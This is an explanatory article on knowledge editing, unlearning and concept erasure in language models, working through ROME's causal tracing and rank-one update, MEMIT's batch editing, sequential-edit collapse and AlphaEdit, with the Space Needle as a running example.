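# Inserting, deleting and erasing knowledge in language models: ROME, MEMIT, concept scrubbing and the search for one framework

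## Facts in a language model and four ways to change them

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is the practice of changing a trained language model so that its answers about chosen facts change and its other behaviour stays the same. Two related fields focus mostly on removal. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data, facts or abilities from a trained model, and concept erasure tries to remove what a model encodes about a whole concept or attribute, such as a city or a person's gender. Much of the appeal of all three is that they avoid the expense of retraining a large model from the beginning each time a fact goes out of date or somebody asks for their data to be removed. In principle, the three look like one operation run forwards and backwards, and several research groups have tried to put them under a single method or theory. Following those attempts requires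 a rough picture of where a fact sits inside a model and a fairly exact idea of what each kind of request is meant to achieve.

### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, which introduced the editing method ROME, uses the Space Needle, an observation tower in Seattle, as its example. The paper's model splits the tower's name into "Space", "Need" and "le", and it reliably ranks "Seattle" first after the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of".

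Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. At every token position the model keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers (a vector) that stands for whatever the model has worked out at that point in the text. Each layer adds two things to it:

h′ = h + a + m

Here h is the hidden state that enters the layer, a is the output of the layer's attention, and m is the output of its MLP ("multi-layer perceptron", also called the feed-forward part). Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the state at "le" can reflect that "Space" and "Need" came before it. The MLP works on each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, the final state is the starting vector plus every layer's contributions. The model turns the last position's final state into probabilities for the next token.

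The model's weights are the numbers in the matrices that compute a and m. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The hidden states and layer outputs are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. A change to the weights lasts, and every copy of the edited model includes it. A change to activations has to happen again each time the model runs, and anyone who runs the original weights without it gets the old behaviour. ROME changes weights, while LEACE, the best-known method for erasing a concept, changes activations.

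### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Researchers who edit facts usually write them as triples: a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). To test a model for a triple, they prompt it with the subject and relation and check whether it produces the object. Triples cover only a narrow range of knowledge, such as capitals, employers and birthplaces. They are of little use for representing how to ride a bicycle or why a proof works.

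The search for where triples live has concentrated on the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. An MLP layer has two matrices. The first, W₁, expands the incoming vector x into a longer one, whose entries correspond to individual neurons, and a simple nonlinear function σ then sets many of those entries to zero or close to it. The second matrix, W₂, turns the result back into a vector of the original size:

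k = σ(W₁x), v = W₂k

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a memory in which each neuron is one entry. A neuron's weights in the first matrix act as a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its weights in the second act as a value that favours certain next tokens. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron. Some patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes", and others were about meaning, such as passages about television shows.

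The evidence on values is thinner. In the upper layers, the token a neuron most promoted matched the word that actually followed its strongest trigger in at most 3.5% of cases, though that is thousands of times better than chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. These results give little reason to think that a single neuron stores "Seattle".

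ROME and its successors therefore use a coarser reading. Meng and colleagues treat the whole vector k that enters the second matrix as the key and the whole vector v that comes out as the value. "Key" and "value" have this sense from here on. At the token "le", k identifies the Space Needle, and v carries properties of the tower, including its city, which attention in later layers can copy to the end of the sentence. The matrix W₂ then stores many such pairs. If all the keys were perpendicular to one another, it could hold each pair without disturbing the rest. Real keys overlap, so changing the value for one key also changes the output for others.

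Much of the mathematics of editing serves to keep that disturbance small, and it uses three tools. Least squares chooses the matrix that minimizes the sum of squared errors over all the pairs. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together across many examples. A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions and removes the rest.

Researchers disagree about whether language models store facts in any ordinary sense. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites other researchers' warning that neurons can show interpretable patterns without "storing" knowledge. Its own analysis found that the usual techniques for locating a fact tend to pick out places related to the entity and miss the rest of the fact. This may not matter much for inserting a fact, since a method only needs some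 place where writing works. It is a greater concern for removing one, because the model may hold the fact in places the technique did not find.

### Four requests about one tower

Zhang and colleagues write the basic operations as arrows. Insertion goes from nothing to a fact (∅ → k), modification from one fact to another (k → k′), and erasure from a fact to nothing (k → ∅). In every case, the edited model should respond differently on k and exactly as before on everything else. The notation makes erasure look like the reverse of insertion, but it doesn't fit the Space Needle example neatly.

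Insertion adds a fact that the model lacks. In June 2026, shortly before the football World Cup, painters turned the tower's roof into a giant soccer ball, according to Space Needle's press release *Seattle Welcomes the World* (2026). A model whose training data end earlier cannot have read about it. A request to insert this fact specifies a complete triple (the tower, the look of its roof, a soccer ball), but not how long the fact holds or which neighbouring facts should be inserted with it, such as what a visitor would see from a plane. Although "nothing" is on the left of the arrow, a language model always outputs some probabilities, so it already had a guess about the roof, which the insertion overwrites.

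An update replaces an established answer. The June press release quotes Ron Sevart as the Space Needle's chief executive, but by 20 November the post had gone to Drew Sheriff, according to KIRO 7's *Space Needle and Chihuly Garden and Glass announce new CEO, Drew Sheriff* (2026). Outdated answers like this are the usual argument for editing. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, points out that even very large models repeat obsolete information and that retraining them can be prohibitively expensive.

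For experiments, though, researchers often prefer a false update, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris. The model gives "Paris" a low probability beforehand, so if the answer changes, the edit must have changed it. The request specifies the subject, the relation and the new object, but not the consequences, such as whether the tower is now in France or whether Seattle has lost its landmark. Taken literally, the condition that everything else stays as before would even rule out placing the tower in France, which can hardly be what anyone wants.

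Someone might instead want to delete the tower's location. If the fact were a private person's home address, this would be an ordinary privacy request. European data protection law includes a "right to be forgotten", and regulators have begun to act on what models do with personal data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the 15-million-euro fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned. Copyright holders make similar demands.

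Developers may also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as instructions for making a pathogen. *ConceptGuard* (2026) gives reasons for doing this after training, including that developers have limited control over what enters through web-scale data and that attackers can bypass a model's training to refuse. It treats unlearning as a candidate solution, but cites evidence that current methods may only obscure the knowledge.

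A deletion request specifies a question and the answer the model should stop giving, but not what it should output instead. The edited model could decline to answer, name Portland, spread its probability evenly over all cities, or respond as if it had never read where the Space Needle stands. Each of these changes the original response, and researchers have based competing definitions of deletion on several of them. The request also doesn't specify how thoroughly to remove the fact. A model that no longer completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" may still connect the tower with the 1962 World's Fair, and the fair with Seattle. Refusal is even weaker evidence of removal because, as Xu and colleagues stress, blocking an output can leave the underlying information recoverable.

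Erasing the concept of Seattle is a larger change, and the phrase has two rather different meanings. One concerns what the model can generate. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) defines concept erasure as a lasting change to the weights after which the model no longer reliably generates knowledge about the concept but keeps its other knowledge and abilities. Erasure succeeds if the model's accuracy on a set of questions about the concept falls to chance. For Seattle, those questions would cover the rain, the ferries and the football team as well as the Space Needle.

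The other job is to remove a concept from the model's activations. *LEACE* (2023) defines a concept as a label on each input, which here could be whether a passage is about Seattle. The concept is erased when no linear classifier can predict the label from the activations better than a constant guess can. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between removing attributes from representations and removing conceptual knowledge from parameters.

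The motives differ too. People who erase labels often want to reduce bias, for example by removing gender from the representations a hiring classifier would use. Or they want to estimate how much a model relies on a concept, so they remove the concept and see what the model gets worse at. *LEACE* does this with parts of speech.

An erasure request leaves open where the concept ends, for example whether it includes the fact that Starbucks began in Seattle. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) contrasts forgetting the Harry Potter books, a definite set of texts, with forgetting Harry Potter, which a model may have picked up from reviews, jokes and fan fiction. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers usually turn a request about an entity into a request about texts by assembling a set of related passages. The boundary of the concept then depends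 on which passages they include. Activation methods have a similar problem, because somebody has to label the passages, and the guarantee covers only the kind of classifier that the researcher chose.

### Scoring a change

Three measures have become standard for insertions and updates. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it. Generalisation is whether it works on rephrasings, such as "Where would a tourist go to see the Space Needle?" Specificity is whether other facts remain unchanged. The hardest tests of specificity use closely related subjects. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still place Pike Place Market in Seattle. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about a place would score perfectly on efficacy and generalisation, so those measures mean little without specificity. Researchers also check that the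 model still writes fluent text, because a bad edit can make it repeat the new object over and over.

In their main test of false facts, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the model afterwards gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. An edit that left the new object, "Paris", at 40% and the old one, "Seattle", at 30% would pass. That is reasonable for an update, which only has to make the new answer more likely than the old one. It would be a poor rule for a deletion, which is supposed to remove the old answer and has no new one to compare it with.

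Unlearning research originally divided the training data into a forget set, the records to remove, and a retain set, all the others. The ideal result is the retrained model, the one that training on the retain set alone would have produced. In the strictest version, described by Xu and colleagues, the unlearned weights must follow the same probability distribution as the retrained ones, and agreement on a list of prompts is not enough. They add that requests about facts often do not fit this scheme, because nobody knows which records the model learned the fact from. For example, thousands of web pages reveal where the Space Needle is, many of them in passing.

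When the target is a fact, the two sets are in practice the questions the model should no longer be able to answer and the questions it should still answer. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe that the forget set needs many phrasings of a few facts, including indirect ones, while the retain set is every fact that does not overlap with the target, which no one can write down in full. Any test samples a tiny part of the retain set, and the most important cases are near the border between the two sets. For example, a request to delete the tower's location does not specify whether the model should still be able to name the landmark on postcards of Seattle, so whoever writes the test has to decide.

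## Inserting one fact: the ROME method

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) inserts a single fact by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues built it to test a hypothesis about where GPT models recall facts, not as a practical tool for large-scale editing. They used one experiment to locate a fact and a formula to write a new one. Later methods built on the formula, but researchers still disagree about whether the locating experiment has much to do with the formula's success.

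### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much a hidden state contributes to a correct answer. It damages the model's representation of the subject, restores one hidden state, and checks how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. This takes three runs on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the tower's name before the first layer, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The words "is in downtown" are left intact, but the model has lost much of the information about which building the sentence concerns, so the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run starts from the same noisy name, but the researchers overwrite the hidden state at one token position and one layer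 with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream normally. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that one state carried much of the information needed to predict it.

Two differences summarize the outcome:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(Seattle, corrupted with that state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

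Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, completes correctly. The model gave the right object an average probability of 27.0%, and the noise cut that to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("le" in the tower's case), brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was the peak at the subject, well before the model produces its answer.

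A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, so this result does not show which component supplied the city. The researchers therefore restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These results are consistent with MLP layers retrieving the city and attention copying it onward.

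Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers restored a hidden state but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had little effect, whereas restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such contrast. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn a name into facts about whatever it refers to.

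These are averages, and individual facts can differ. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mostly on "Madame". The need to restore ten layers at once also suggests that the information builds up gradually. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 because it lay near the centre of the MLP effect.

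### Choosing the key and the value

To edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k that represents the tower and a value v that leads the model to answer "Paris".

To get the key, ROME runs text ending in "Space Needle" through the model and takes the vector that enters the second MLP matrix at the last token, "le". Attention lets earlier words influence this vector, so ROME puts various short random prefixes before the name and averages the resulting vectors. The paper's main text gives the number of prefixes as 50, but its implementation appendix gives 20. Averaging helps a little, since ROME's overall score on the paper's main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1 without prefixes. Using longer prefixes, or more of them, made hardly any difference.

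For the value, ROME searches for a vector that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP layer's output at "le". The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but adjusts only this vector, not the model's weights. It takes at most 20 steps.

There is a complication here. In the prompt, the tower's name comes before the words "is in the city of", so the model computes k before it has read which property the question is about. The same key serves for the tower's city, its height and its architect, and the new value will replace whatever the layer used to supply for all of them. A vector that pushed towards "Paris" and nothing else could turn the tower into something unrecognizable. ROME therefore minimizes a sum of two terms:

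L(v) = −log P(Paris | prompt, v) + KL(predictions with v ‖ original predictions)

The first term, which ROME averages over the random prefixes, falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second uses the prompt "Space Needle is a" and penalizes any change in what the model predicts next, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Meng and colleagues say this term protects the subject's "essence", and they call a failure to protect it essence drift.

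One short prompt can protect only some of the model's knowledge about the subject. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Deriving the update

The last step is to change the second MLP matrix, called W here, so that it returns v when it receives k. Infinitely many matrices would do that, so ROME picks the one that least alters the key-value pairs W already stores.

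Let K be a matrix whose columns are the old keys, and V a matrix whose columns are the corresponding old values. The derivation assumes that W is already the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that it satisfies

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that minimizes the squared error on the old pairs and stores the new pair exactly:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

This is least squares with an equality constraint, a classical problem. The standard approach is to introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, with one entry for each coordinate of the constraint, and to set the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero. The result is

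Ŵ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Now write C for KKᵀ and subtract the first equation from this one. The old values V cancel, which leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. If C is invertible, then

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into Ŵk = v gives the multipliers:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is the target output for the key minus the old matrix's output for it. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so each of its rows is a multiple of that row. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

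Because V cancels, the edit doesn't require knowing which facts the layer stores. The old keys matter only through C, their uncentred covariance (the formula does not subtract the mean). Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model and sampling from all tokens, not just names. A sample is enough because multiplying C by a constant leaves Ŵ unchanged.

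The formula does not depend on W being an optimal fit, an assumption that may look doubtful because training never explicitly fit the matrix to a list of pairs. Minimizing the total change in the layer's outputs on the old keys, ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖², subject to the same constraint, gives the same update for any W.

### A two-dimensional example

The update shifts the output for any other key q by Λ(kᵀC⁻¹q). The inverse of the covariance C shrinks directions that are common among the old keys relative to rare ones, so the update changes the output less for keys along the common directions.

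Suppose a tiny memory has stored five keys, four of them equal to (1,0) and one equal to (0,1). Then C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the new pair be k = (1,1) and v = (3,0). The calculation goes as follows:

- The old matrix returns Wk = (1,1), so the gap v − Wk is (2, −1).
- C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
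- Λ = (2, −1) / 1.25 = (1.6, −0.8).
- The added matrix Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ has the rows (0.4, 1.6) and (−0.2, −0.8).
- The new matrix Ŵ has the rows (1.4, 1.6) and (−0.2, 0.2).

Multiplying Ŵ by (1,1) gives (3,0), as required. The common key (1,0) used to map to itself and now maps to (1.4, −0.2), a shift of (0.4, −0.2). The rare key (0,1) now maps to (1.6, 0.2), a shift of (1.6, −0.8), four times as large.

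The squared disturbance, summed over the five old keys, is 4 × 0.2 + 3.2 = 4. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which ignores the covariance, would shift both kinds of key equally, by (1, −0.5), for a total of 6.25. Using C reduces the total damage but concentrates it on keys that are unusual in Wikipedia text.

The edit does not change the output for keys where kᵀC⁻¹q is zero, so the key (4, −1) still returns itself. Similarly, whether the model still places Pike Place Market in Seattle after an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris depends on how much the two keys overlap once C⁻¹ has reweighted them.

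### Results on zsRE and CounterFact

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a question-answering dataset used in earlier work on editing. Each of the 10,000 records they used had a statement to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. ROME scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% on paraphrases. MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict the right change to the weights, reached 99.3% on paraphrases, but only when it was trained on zsRE.

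ROME's specificity was 24.2%, the same as that of the unedited GPT-2 XL. The score was low because the unedited model already got most of the unrelated facts wrong. An edit is unlikely to harm a random fact about another subject, so nearly every other method scored within about a point of that figure, and the test could hardly detect damage.

The researchers therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts. Each record comes with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is the true answer. An edit passes on a neighbour if the model still prefers the true object to the new one. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

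| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spreads the new answer to the neighbours, while limiting the weight changes mostly confines the new answer to the original wording. ROME was the only method in the comparison to avoid both problems. Its specificity was less than three points below the unedited model's. ROME's results were similar on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, where ordinary fine-tuning got only 10.3% of the neighbours right.

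The scores somewhat overstate the edit's success, because they only require the new object to be more probable than the old one. The new object's probability was higher by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers also compared generated text for 50 inserted facts. They rated ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from the limited form of fine-tuning. They also found ROME's text a bit less fluent, a difference that did not show up in the automatic fluency score.

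These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small, old models and from inserting one fact at a time, a restriction that MEMIT later removed.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that causal tracing had correctly located where the model stores facts. When they tried edits at different layers and tokens, editing at the last token of the subject worked best, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects peaked. But both peaks came from averages over many facts, so they could coincide even if the layer tracing identifies for a particular fact was unrelated to the best layer for editing it.

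Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, traced each one, and then edited it with ROME separately at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new object's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work better at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

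The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they look. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from edits failing at that last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues found stronger evidence when they repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with several other editing tasks. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing also predicted little when they measured success on paraphrases or neighbouring subjects.

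One of the extra tasks was erasure, in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. Knowing where a fact sits made almost no difference to erasure, although it ought to help most there. Tracing helped most, but added only about three points, in an artificial task that copied the tracing set-up, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

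Hase and colleagues still see value in causal tracing. They think it shows where a model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an intervention best changes the model's output. They credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average, though they note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence for that too. They tentatively suggest that ROME succeeds at the "wrong" layers because an edit in one layer can override information that earlier or later layers add. On this view, a given fact is stored in only some of the many layers that could store it.

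That is close to what Meng and colleagues had already conjectured about the middle layers. If those layers are interchangeable, we should not expect the trace of a single fact to identify the best one to edit. Their account of how models recall facts can then still be right, but a trace can't be used to choose where to edit. The conjecture also depends on how interchangeable layers are, and the two papers cite conflicting evidence on this. Meng and colleagues refer to a finding that layers can be swapped with little change in behaviour, whereas Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping them badly damages the model.

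In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers and found that these outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that also holds for the larger vectors that ROME writes, later layers could use "Paris" whether it came from layer 6 or layer 16, which would make overriding much easier to explain.

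Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They describe facts as distributed but still readable. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Altering that neuron to change one answer would risk changing the other.

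This may partly explain why Knowledge Neurons did so badly on CounterFact. That method, by Dai and colleagues, narrows a fact down to about ten neurons or fewer and edits only those. Its efficacy was 28.7%, barely above the unedited model's 22.2%.

Even when a fact is distributed across many neurons, some may matter more than others. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each time the model ran, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. A fact could therefore depend on a fairly small set of strongly active neurons that is still too large for an edit to ten of them to succeed.

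ROME writes one vector strong enough to outweigh these neurons, so it does not have to identify any of them. The neurons in other layers that helped to produce "Seattle" keep their old weights.

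## Inserting thousands of facts: MEMIT and later methods

Running ROME once for each new fact soon breaks the model. When Meng and colleagues tried this on GPT-J with false facts from CounterFact, ROME did well up to 10 edits but was getting worse by 32. Their next method, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), computes thousands of edits together and spreads them over several layers. It stored 10,000 facts at once, which made large-scale insertion look almost solved in 2022. Later research has concentrated on edits that arrive one after another and on answers that the model must generate without help from the test, neither of which the MEMIT test covered.

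### One least-squares problem for all the facts

ROME forces a single new pair into the matrix W exactly. Doing that for thousands of pairs could wreck the old ones, so MEMIT accepts a small error on every pair, old or new. Let the columns of K₀ and V₀ be the old keys and values, and let the columns of K and V be the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimizes

‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK − V‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives the normal equations, the standard condition for a least-squares solution:

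Ŵ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

Now write Ŵ = W + Δ and C = K₀K₀ᵀ. If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, then WC = V₀K₀ᵀ, and subtracting this removes the old values:

Δ(C + KKᵀ) = VKᵀ − WKKᵀ = (V − WK)Kᵀ

The matrix R = V − WK holds the gaps between the target outputs for the new keys and the layer's current outputs. Multiplying by the inverse gives the update:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

As in ROME, the old pairs affect the update only through C. Multiplying C by a constant changes MEMIT's update, though it made no difference to ROME's. Meng and colleagues average kkᵀ over sampled keys and multiply the result by a number λ, typically 15,000, as if the layer held 15,000 old keys. A larger λ preserves old facts better but writes new ones more weakly.

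In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, the update moved the output for the new key from (1,1) to (3,0). MEMIT's formula moves it only 56% of the way, to about (2.11, 0.44), and doubling C would reduce that to 38%. Moving only part of the way is a disadvantage when there are few facts to insert. In that case, ROME generalised better to rephrasings than MEMIT, though with slightly lower specificity.

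### Sharing the change among six layers

MEMIT spreads the change across several MLP layers instead of putting it all into one matrix, because earlier evidence suggested that edits are more robust when the weights change less. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing pointed to as helping to recall facts.

For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a hidden state at layer 8, at the last token of the subject, that would make the model produce the new object. Layers 3 to 8 together have to close the gap between the current hidden state and this target. MEMIT edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, then layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which has to close the rest. If every layer wrote exactly its share, the six contributions would be equal.

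After editing each layer, MEMIT runs the prompts through the model again. The edit to layer 3 changes the hidden states that enter layers 4 to 8, so the keys in those layers change too. An update computed from the old keys would store the fact under keys that the prompts no longer produce. Rerunning the prompts also measures the remaining gap to the target hidden state, so edits to later layers can add what the soft least-squares solution left out of earlier ones.

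### Ten thousand facts in one batch

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. These are the percentages:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

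The zsRE specificity test rarely detects damage, so ROME's score of 0.9% means the model had more or less stopped working. On 10,000 false facts from CounterFact, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalisation, but specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Fine-tuning matched MEMIT's efficacy but made the model's text so repetitive that it was useless. MEMIT did almost as well on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

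### When edits arrive one after another

The Space Needle's roof changed in June 2026, and the tower's chief executive changed in November. Anyone keeping a model up to date would receive requests to add facts like these over a period of months, and most researchers now test that case, where each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one.

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied CounterFact edits one at a time to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and some of its ability at ordinary language tasks. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost everything inserted so far, fail the language tasks and stop accepting new edits. MEMIT lasted longer, about 1,400 edits in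 one run on GPT-J, and made the model forget roughly a third as many facts as ROME did along the way.

The researchers also measured how far the edited layer's weights had moved from their original values. The distance grew steadily and then jumped at the moment of collapse. They suggest that the other layers can no longer use the edited layer's output once it differs too much from what they learned to work with.

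Some of ROME's fatal edits were just as destructive when they were made first. They moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Part of the problem was that ROME's code computed its keys inconsistently, and a corrected version called R-ROME is more stable. But in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R-ROME on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and after 1,000 edits, only 3% to 11% of them still worked, even by the field's usual scoring.

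Another of their tests shows MEMIT's weakness more clearly. They split 100 facts into five batches of 20 and used MEMIT to insert them into Llama-3-8B one batch after another. The first batch worked well initially but deteriorated as later batches were added, and the later batches worked less well even when first inserted. MEMIT did best when it inserted all the facts in a single batch. Adding each new request to one growing batch and recomputing it from the original weights would therefore avoid some of the damage, but the work would have to be redone every time.

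Distance between weights doesn't explain what the model loses. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in a toy two-layer transformer trained on 2,048 made-up entities arranged in rings. Each fact stated which entity was one to four steps from another on a ring. After training, the model's representations of the entities also formed rings, and it could work out facts it had never seen. A single ROME edit often bent or destroyed the ring. The more an edit distorted the distances between the representations, the more accuracy fell, and the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in that fall.

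False facts did more damage the further they were from the truth. Moving an entity's neighbour by one step lowered accuracy on seen facts by about 2 percentage points, while moving it by four steps lowered it by more than 75. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B Instruct when the researchers used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months. The larger the error in the statements, the more the ring of months deformed and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

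If cities are arranged in a similar way, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Tacoma should do less harm than one that moves it to Paris. This distortion plausibly explains the harm from a single edit. It is less clear whether it builds up over thousands of edits, because most of the evidence comes from single edits in a very small model.

### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off by allowing only changes that leave the output for every old key untouched. A change Δ does this if ΔK₀ = 0. Such a change lies in what the paper calls the null space of K₀, meaning that it acts only along directions that no old key uses.

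To find those directions, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the old keys use it. It collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix U and forms the projection P = UUᵀ. Multiplying any update by P removes the part that would affect old keys. Since the projection already protects them, AlphaEdit drops C from the objective. It adds a penalty on the size of the update, and another on changes to the keys K_p of facts that earlier edits inserted. The solution is

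Δ = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The guarantee is weaker in practice than on paper. In the two-dimensional example above, the old keys use both directions, so the null space is empty and AlphaEdit could not insert anything. Eigenvalues in real models are rarely exactly zero either, so Fang and colleagues count everything below 0.01 as zero. The method also protects only what a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts represents.

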